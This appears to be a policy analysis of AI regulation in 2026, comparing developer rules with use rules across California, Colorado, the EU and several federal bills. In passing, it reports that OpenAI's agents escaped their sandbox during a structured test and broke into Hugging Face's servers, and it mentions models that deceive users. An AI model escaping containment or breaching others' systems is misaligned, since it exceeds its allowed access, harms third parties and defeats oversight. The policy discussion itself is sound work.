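The federal government has not gone as far. In October 2026 an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law in this inquiry.

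The FTC's power over *unfair* practices could in principle cover a developer's conduct before it sells anything. The agency would have to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. The second requirement resembles the least-cost avoider test, and people can do little to protect themselves when an escaped agent attacks a server that holds their data. It is less certain that a break-in at another company's servers counts as an injury to consumers.

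Even if the FTC wins such a case, it generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice; it has to obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company violates it. An order can still affect how a developer builds its models, and Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to model design.

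## Do developer rules or use rules cost more?

Premise 5 is that developer rules damage research and open models, a wider harm than an FTC order that could be expensive for OpenAI or Anthropic. Opponents of SB 1047 explained in some detail how this damage would happen, and the laws passed since then provide a partial test of their predictions. Use rules cost money too, and both Colorado and the European Union have postponed theirs.

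### How would SB 1047 have hurt open models?

In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng (2024) began with legal uncertainty, imagining a developer who releases a model with safeguards that seem reasonable and a few years later faces an aggressive prosecutor and a jury that disagrees. The draft also required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, what harms their models might cause, though even leading researchers weren't sure. Ng expected some developers to hold back their best models as a result.

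Legislators removed the criminal penalties for perjury in August, but a court could still have judged with hindsight whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". The later state laws mostly avoid this problem. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow a framework it wrote itself. The developer can therefore know fairly well in advance what it must do, but the drawback is that the law requires less.

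Responsibility for altered copies is a harder problem, because SB 1047's duties could have amounted to a ban on very capable open models. This seems to be the strongest part of the case against the bill. But the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it could have harmed universities only indirectly, if a large developer withheld a model it would otherwise have published and researchers had no good substitute.

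Substitutes are easier to find now than in 2024, because Chinese developers publish models not far behind the best hosted ones. Students can also learn a lot from small open models that cost far less than $100 million to train. But neither would fully replace a leading American open model, particularly if China restricts exports of its models.

Li also feared that the shutdown duty would deter people from building on open models, but the final bill exempted copies outside the developer's control. In June 2026, customers suddenly lost access to models hosted by Anthropic because of a federal order, not a safety law for developers.

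The last worry was that large companies would gain from rules that small ones couldn't afford to follow. Ng pointed out that many open-source contributors have no revenue to pay for lobbyists, auditors and lawyers. The draft would have let a five-person board charge developers fees and change the threshold at which a fine-tuned model came under its oversight. Ng thought that lobbyists would target the board and that even small teams might need an auditor. The final bill replaced that board and set a fixed $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

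Ng's underlying point, that fixed costs burden small companies more than large ones, is sound. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million, 1% for one that earns $500 million and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. SB 1047 had no revenue threshold, so a start-up that spent $150 million on computing power before it had any customers would have had the same duties as Google.

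The later laws reserve their full duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, which makes it hard to argue that they protect the largest companies from small rivals. But a developer with almost no revenue could train a very dangerous model without facing those full duties. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily on research and plans to release no product until it reaches superintelligence. Ball would instead base the threshold on a company's annual spending on AI research and development.

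### What have the new developer rules cost?

California's official estimates mostly cover the state's own spending. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that a July 2025 draft of SB 53 would cost the Department of Justice about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. Legislators later dropped the audits in that draft and had another agency receive incident reports, so the real figure will differ.

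A dedicated regulator would cost much more. A proposed California ballot measure would create a commission to oversee certain frontier AI companies. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected this to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly recovered through fees, assessments and penalties. The office was uncertain whether companies would also change their research or investment in response.

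The relevant cost to companies is what they spend only because of the law. Ball argues that publishing a safety framework is not a major burden on large developers, since most of them already write one. If he is right, SB 53 adds lawyers' time, some reporting and the risk of a fine, but not a new testing programme. His view carries some weight because he is generally wary of AI regulation, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement of costs. If competition later tempted companies to cut back on testing and the law stopped them, the law would cost them more but also do more good.

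The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. The European Commission's original 2021 cost estimate for the AI Act doesn't cover these duties, because legislators added them later. When the Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, it acknowledged that it had no reliable calculation of the Act's cost to businesses, since most of the rules had not yet started to apply.

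SB 53's full duties probably apply to only a few developers. Outsiders can't easily establish the exact number, because a company's revenue may be public but the computing power used to train its models usually isn't.

Premise 5 depends on whether these developers publish fewer open models. Amazon released the weights of Ergo 11 months after SB 53 took effect, so the law has not stopped every large American company from publishing a strong model. But we can't tell from one release whether the law delayed or discouraged others. A fall in open releases during 2026 wouldn't prove that it had, because a company may also close its models to protect its revenue or keep its methods from competitors.

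A fairer test would compare how often covered developers published weights before and after January 2026, and then subtract the change among similar developers that the law doesn't cover:

effect = (after − before, covered) − (after − before, not covered)

Even this would be weak evidence. Each group is small and releases few models, so one company's change of strategy could look like an effect of the law. The covered companies are also, by definition, larger than the others.

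### Colorado's AI Act, which never took effect

In May 2024, Colorado passed SB 24-205, the best-known American attempt at a broad use rule. It applied to AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. According to Curl and Rozenshtein, it required developers of these systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination, through risk management programmes and impact assessments. These developers included companies that build hiring or lending software. The Act was mainly a use rule because its duties depended on a system's purpose, not on how powerful its model was.

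Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on a revision, and in August 2025 they delayed the Act until the end of June 2026. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block it, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026). LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that on 14 May the state repealed the Act and replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, with a deadline of 1 January 2027.

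PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes Colorado's new law as shifting attention from the technology to its real-world results, which is roughly what Ng recommends. But the law still covers many organisations. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that it includes nonprofits and has no exemption for small businesses. It covers tools that use personal data to make, guide or assist decisions about jobs, loans, insurance, housing, education, health care and essential public services, if their output has more than a trivial influence on the decision.

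For example, a Colorado landlord with 40 flats who uses software to rank applicants would have to tell them about the software, explain its role to anyone it helped reject, and give them a way to correct wrong information about themselves. The same landlord would probably be exempt from California's rules on automated decisions, which start on 1 January 2027. Those rules apply only to businesses with more than about $28 million in yearly revenue, personal data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such data.

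Colorado's law is close to taking effect, but its details are still in dispute. The state's Department of Law published interim draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on them on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce complained that the final rules would arrive shortly before the deadline and asked for at least 12 months to comply. It also objected that the department had provided no quantitative analysis of what the rules would cost businesses.

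The department answered earlier complaints by promising to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust. Crenshaw pointed out that this promise doesn't bind the state later. Technology and banking groups also found the timetable too tight, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. Mills reported in October that enforcement was suspended because of the xAI suit, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still advised organisations to treat 1 January as the deadline.

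Discrimination is also hard to regulate because people disagree about what a fair decision is. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which are incompatible with each other. For example, a lender that applies the same cut-off for expected repayment to two groups will often approve a larger share of one than the other. Ng's claim that regulators can say reasonably precisely what an application should do is therefore less true of lending than of medical devices.

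### Why did the EU delay its rules for high-risk uses?

The EU's AI Act has a much larger set of use rules. Companies that sell "high-risk" systems have to manage risks, check their data, keep records, make human oversight possible and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Weeks before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

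| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation gives two reasons. Technical standards, which tell companies in practical detail how to comply, were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The standards bodies had missed an August 2025 deadline. Without standards, companies would have had to work out the requirements themselves, often with expensive outside help. In a Commission survey of firms that had volunteered to comply early, a fifth of respondents thought this would raise their costs by at least 80%. Only 44 firms took part, so the figure is a rough indication at best.

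The delay may exempt some products from the rules for much longer. If a company starts selling a type of system before the new date, it can keep selling that type under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. A hospital diagnosis assistant that reached the market in July 2028 could be exempt for years.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, gives the Commission's estimates. The delay would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The whole package of changes to the Act, as first proposed, would save up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that (€222.75 million) would come from dropping the duty on companies to ensure that their staff understand AI. The duty was modest, but it was expensive because it applied to every company that provided or used an AI system, even for something harmless. The final regulation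 kept a weaker version of the duty, so the saving will probably be smaller.

These figures have serious limits. The Commission did no separate impact assessment, and the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* called the savings estimates for the wider package overly simplistic and one-sided. An estimate of companies' savings leaves out harms to others, such as applicants rejected by a faulty hiring system while the rules are delayed. Consumer groups also warned that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance, while Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU had only postponed excessive demands on high-risk systems, not removed them.

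In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would cost at most around €10,000 for a company that already followed normal business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. It expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to count as high-risk. It now accepts that several of these estimates may have been too low.

### Few firms or many?

Ball doesn't directly compare developer rules and use rules, but two of his claims could be used to argue that use rules cost more. He thinks transparency duties for frontier developers affect a few very rich companies, and that the number and variety of state AI laws are the greater danger to the industry. Curl and Rozenshtein count more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, and almost 150 became law. Many of those are narrow, so the total overstates the burden on any one company. Ball proposed that Congress require transparency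 from frontier developers and, for three years, block several kinds of state law aimed at AI developers, including laws on algorithmic discrimination. Under his proposal, states could still regulate how professionals such as therapists use AI.

The underlying arithmetic is simple:

total compliance cost = number of organisations covered × average cost for each

In a hypothetical example, ten developers each spend $10 million a year to comply with a developer rule, for a total of $100 million. A use rule that costs each business $10,000 reaches the same total once it covers 10,000 businesses. If it covers more, it costs more overall, even though each business pays a thousandth of what each developer would.

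Use rules can also cost governments money, because public agencies use AI too. StateScoop's *California’s high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report* describes a legislative estimate for AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions. The state's water board said the bill could cost that agency alone millions of dollars. This isn't directly comparable with the $2 million for the Justice Department to enforce SB 53, because the water board's cost would come from complying with a law rather than enforcing it.

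Ng has a good reply to this argument. The main cost he attributes to developer rules is the loss of models that companies would otherwise have published, and compliance budgets don't include that loss. Suppose a law leads one developer not to publish a model that 50,000 teams would have used, each gaining $2,000 a year. That loss is another $100 million, which doubles the cost of the developer rule in the example. Counting only regulated companies could badly understate the cost of developer rules. The reply applies most to SB 1047's duty of care and least to SB 53, which lets a developer publish any model as long as it follows its own framework and reports honestly.

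Defenders of use rules can also argue that legislators choose how broad to make them. California's revenue and data thresholds exempt many small businesses that Colorado's law covers, and the bans Ng prefers, on fake reviews and deepfake pornography, cost honest businesses very little.

But use rules can affect open models too. The EU's July regulation also bans systems that foreseeably generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. It suggests cleaning the training data or training the system to refuse, and says corrective measures should suit how the provider released the system, including as open source. A small team that publishes an image generator may therefore need safeguards even if it has no revenue and has not trained a model near the frontier. In Premise 5, such effects count only against developer rules.

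| | California SB 53 (developer rule) | Colorado SB 26-189 (use rule) | EU high-risk duties (use rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | A few large developers have the full duties | Organisations of any size that use AI in important decisions about people, and nonprofits too | Companies that sell or use high-risk systems, perhaps 5–15% of AI applications |
| Cost per company | Probably small beside a revenue of over $500 million; official estimates cover state spending | No quantitative analysis with the draft rules, according to Crenshaw | Around €10,000 in the 2021 estimate, possibly too low |
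| Harms addressed | Rare catastrophes, such as mass-casualty weapons | Unfair or mistaken decisions about work, credit, housing and care | Unsafe products and violations of basic rights |
| Main uncertainty | Whether developers publish fewer or later open models | How many organisations use a covered tool | What compliance costs once standards exist |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | December 2027 and August 2028 |

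Complying with the two broad use rules probably costs more in total than complying with SB 53. But SB 53 can't replace them, because a developer's plan for preventing bioweapons doesn't help a tenant who was turned away over a faulty ranking.

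## How have legislatures drawn the line between models and uses?

The European Union started with roughly the approach Ng wanted it to keep. Under the AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021, a company's duties depended on what its system was for. Software that ranked job applicants, for example, would have been high-risk, while a spam filter would not. The proposal had no separate rules for the underlying models.

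This approach was hard to apply to models that have no particular purpose. The hospital software company would have had to show that its diagnosis assistant met the Act's requirements, including some about training data that only the model's developer had seen. In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the member states' governments proposed extending some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for separate duties on the developers of such models, regardless of how the models were used.

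France, Germany and Italy tried to stop this in November 2023, near the end of the negotiations. They argued in a joint paper that the risks lie in AI's applications rather than the technology itself, which is very close to premise 1. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards" describing what their models can do and where they fail, with no fines at first. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, and both companies had lobbied against binding rules. Even so, the three governments accepted more than Ng's conclusion allows, because a model card is the developer's responsibility whatever the application.

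### What the EU settled on

The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. It requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

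The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. On the earlier assumptions about chips and prices, that much computing would cost about $14 million. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold does. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and lets the Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The EU therefore accepts much of premise 3, that computation is a poor measure of danger, but still regulates developers.

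Oddly for a law that started with uses, the Act's duties on model developers apply before its high-risk duties, which were the core of the original proposal. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and the duties on model developers since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine those developers on 2 August 2026, though models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The high-risk duties now start in December 2027 at the earliest. So in December 2026 a lab can breach EU law by skipping its safety tests, while the Act's high-risk rules mostly don't yet bind a company that sells careless hiring software.

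The EU can fine model developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum is €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

### Why did Newsom veto SB 1047?

Newsom is sometimes said to have come to accept the argument for regulating applications, and part of his official veto message supports this because it closely resembles Ng's argument. Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 "does not take into account whether an AI system is deployed in high ...", makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. The bill would instead have applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them.

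Newsom also warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, so the public might feel safer than it was. This agrees with premise 3 about size. But if small models can be dangerous, the obvious remedy is to cover more models or choose them better, which would mean regulating models more.

Newsom also wrote in his veto message that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California can't wait for a major catastrophe before it acts. This is hard to reconcile with premise 4, at least in the form that lets society tolerate the first few cases and then target the applications responsible. Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the month before the veto, but he did not claim that they made protocols for developers unnecessary.

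In the message, Newsom therefore accepts the applications argument as a reason against this bill, with its strict duties and crude threshold, but not Ng's conclusion that the law should contain no rules for developers. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and was willing for California to act alone if Congress did nothing.

### What changed before SB 53?

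Newsom was already working with Fei-Fei Li and other researchers on an alternative when he announced the veto, Axios reported. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led a working group with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. In its final report, published in June 2025, the group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check them, and that the law protect whistleblowers and require incident reports. Wiener then revised SB 53 to follow many of these recommendations.

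SB 53 also met less resistance from large developers than SB 1047, which Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Congress had still not passed a federal law on frontier AI.

SB 53 only partly answered Newsom's veto message. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and still applies whether or not anyone uses a model in a high-risk environment. It added a revenue threshold, which does not address small, dangerous models. A state agency must review the definitions each year, but only the legislature can change them. The bill did lighten developers' duties, since it has no standard of reasonable care for a court to interpret. Newsom probably objected mainly to strict and uncertain duties for developers, and much less to regulating developers at all.

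### A question of state and federal power

Congress can override state laws on AI, and since 2025 much of the argument has been about which ones it should. The first attempt, a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, made no distinction between models and uses. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

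The next serious attempt to preempt state AI laws relied on the distinction between models and uses. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but let states regulate the use and deployment of AI. In return, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had federal duties much like those in SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

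The draft gave Ng half of what he wanted. It would have limited states to regulating uses of AI, but only because the federal government would regulate the developers. Trahan's office described the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" and expected state attorneys general to help enforce the new standards. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the draft would turn a minimum standard for state laws into a federal maximum.

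In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but judged that its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good. He found a deeper problem with the wording, because "development" covered everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Courts would probably look at what a state law does in practice rather than what it claims to regulate.

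In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court considered California's ban on selling meat from pigs that couldn't walk. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for how slaughterhouses operate. The Court struck down the ban as it applied to federally inspected slaughterhouses, because banning the sale of the meat in effect regulated how they operated.

Under the draft, judges would have had to draw the line between technology and application for each state law that somebody challenged, which is harder than drawing it in an essay. Suppose a state required every diagnosis chatbot to refuse to suggest drug doses for children. If the hospital software company could comply by adding a filter, the law would regulate deployment and stand. If only retraining the model worked, a court might call it a rule about development and strike it down. The answer could change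 as filters improve. Bullock expected the draft to override Colorado's new law on automated decisions, which is mainly a use rule, and thought that state laws protecting children from chatbots might be overridden too.

Bullock still wanted a federal law, because states lack the staff and legal powers to make developer rules work. Illinois requires audits but doesn't let any agency write detailed rules for them. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, so auditors may compete for business by being lenient. California can't do much about a vague framework either, and Bullock cites xAI as a company that complies with SB 53 by publishing only a cursory one.

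### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a shorter bill with a narrower preemption clause. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about disclosing how they handle catastrophic risks, having outsiders audit them, or reporting incidents. States could still protect children, regulate what deployers and users do with AI, and apply general laws such as those on consumer protection. The preemption clause has no end date, unlike the one in the June draft.

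The sponsors aimed the clause at the three existing state laws, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The text is less clear, since a court would have to decide whether a duty that California imposed in 2025 is "new". The clause also may not cover a state law that required developers to take reasonable care, as SB 1047 would have done, because that isn't obviously a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. Read literally, the bill overrides the light state duties and may leave room for heavier ones, though a developer would surely argue in court that Congress meant to settle the whole matter.

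The bill places new federal duties on developers in tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it deploys the model. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor each year. For companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending, a licensed independent organisation must continuously assess whether their precautions are good enough.

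"Good enough" here means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Ng told the Senate in 2023 that nobody can sensibly do this calculation for a technology with so many uses. His objection is strong against this part of the bill, because an assessor can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack but can only guess at the total benefit of everything people might do with it. A standard based only on whether the developer had reduced the danger to a stated level would be easier to apply.

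A plainer fault is that the official in charge could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Yet the bill requires that official to set the threshold so that it captures the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. The European Commission can move the EU's threshold in either direction.

The bill is much stronger than the state laws on internal use. Loss of control of a model counts as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI's July break-in would probably have qualified if the models involved were large enough. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a developer's training, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final order at most 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Bullock had criticised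 the June order against Anthropic's Fable model for relying on export powers designed for other purposes. The bill would make these suspension orders the government's only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

An emergency order could be precise, for instance by barring a model from certain purposes or groups of users. Such an order would restrict use, but it would be addressed to the developer because the developer controls the servers. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them. Someone unconnected to them who had downloaded the weights could apparently keep using the model.

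### Three other federal proposals

The same day, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to require large AI providers to be able to shut down their systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers companies that offer a system through a hosted service and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if developing the system took more than $100 million of computing power. Because the trigger includes offering a hosted service, the bill could cover a large deployer that runs a product on somebody else's model but would not cover a developer that only publishes weights.

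The bill lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident, but excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test, mostly using a model that OpenAI had not offered to anyone. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left their sandbox, but the company would have a good defence. The draft is dated 13 July, before the public knew about the break-in, which may explain the gap.

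The main Senate negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In early September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill within a week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised what Reuters had learned about the draft, which would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. The senators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. All three states had dropped SB 1047's duty of care, so in that respect the Senate draft was closer to the vetoed bill than to anything that had passed.

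A day later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described agreement as elusive and said President Trump still opposed regulation. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer then released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, but states could set stricter rules. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Republican from Utah, welcomed the room it leaves for states to set their own safeguards.

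| Proposal in 2026 | Whom it covers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million have the main duties | Blocks laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations, in tiers by revenue and spending | Blocks new duties on developers in three areas, with no end date |
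| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Providers that earn $500 million or more from a costly hosted system | No clause overriding AI safety laws |
| Senate draft, September | Developers of the most advanced models | Overrides state AI laws |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Frontier developers | States may go further |

Congress had passed none of these by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

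All five proposals would put duties on developers or on the companies that host the most expensive systems. The disagreement in Congress has moved from whether to regulate developers to who should regulate them and how strictly. Ng's distinction still determines what the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states.

### Regulating the company

A rule can also apply to any organisation of a certain kind, regardless of which models it has trained or what people do with them. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, set out the case for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They suggested covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They compared this with banking, where regulators supervise the whole bank because one failure in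 its procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

Their case against model triggers adds to Hooker's point that small models can outperform larger ones. A model can also do better on many tasks by spending longer on each answer, and that computation happens after training. The amount of training computation is itself hard to define, because a legislature would have to decide whether to count the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers restarted. Someone must also decide whether a small model inherits the legal status of a large model that produced a better design for it.

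A trigger based directly on dangerous capabilities would avoid these puzzles, but if a developer took on legal duties only after finding that its model can help make a weapon, it would have a reason not to test for that ability.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are nearly as critical of use triggers. They discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments for AI used in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. A firm might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on a social network, because the network's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A rule for users also helps little if the model has learned to deceive them, since they can't detect the deception and may be its victims.

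Ball and Ramakrishnan agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that safety usually isn't a property of the model alone. Ng used the same idea to argue for regulating applications. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude instead that the law should focus on the companies that train models, because those companies mostly also run the most widely used systems built around them. A company can also create dangers that involve no single model, such as leaking a valuable training method or failing to spot a saboteur on its staff. The July break-in fits their argument well, because the faults lay in OpenAI's sandboxes, its monitoring and its response to warnings, and measuring the model's size would not have revealed them.

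A threshold based on company spending is a good answer to premise 3, because the legislature only has to claim that the companies spending the most are likely to reach new dangers first, not that computation tracks danger. Spending is also a proxy, but officials can follow it more easily, and the list of top spenders changes more slowly than the list of top models. Companies might split themselves up to stay below the threshold, but American law has long had ways to treat related firms as one, and the FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together.

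A rule triggered by a company's characteristics still regulates the developer, so it doesn't answer the rest of Ng's argument. Its costs depend on what it requires the company to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave that open, with possibilities ranging from simple disclosure to supervision as strict as a nuclear plant's.

### What a spending threshold misses

Two hypothetical companies show the trade-off between spending and compute thresholds. The first spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research and builds very capable models, none of which takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The second spends $250 million a year and trains one model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of about $170 million. A $1 billion spending threshold would cover only the first company, while a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover only the second.

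The FRONTIER Act combines the two tests, but a company must meet both to have the full duties. The bill would therefore not cover the first company at all and would give the second only the lightest duties. Safe Superintelligence, Ball's example of a lab that spends heavily without selling anything, would also be exempt from the framework and audit duties as long as its revenue stays below $50 million. Making either test sufficient would close these gaps but cover more companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, praised the link to research spending because it spares start-ups, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

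Ball and Ramakrishnan admit a more serious weakness. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, developers far behind the frontier could release models that help people make biological weapons, and a rule for the richest companies wouldn't cover those developers. They have no very good answer to this. Strict controls on who may own or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement, so Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly recommend investing heavily to make infrastructure harder to attack.

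In 2025 they treated this as a problem for later. In 2026, open models are only three to seven months behind the best hosted ones, at least by most measures, so the problem now limits what company-based rules can do in practice. Such rules can make the first developer to reach a dangerous capability test for it, report it and guard the weights. After that, the rules mostly affect how much warning everyone else gets.

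The executive branch is considering another company-based scheme, according to Lawfare. All frontier developers would have to follow the rules of a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. American stockbrokers already work under such a body. One for AI could update technical rules faster than Congress, and would know more about the models than most officials do. But large developers might write rules that suit themselves, as LeCun has accused them of wanting to do all along.
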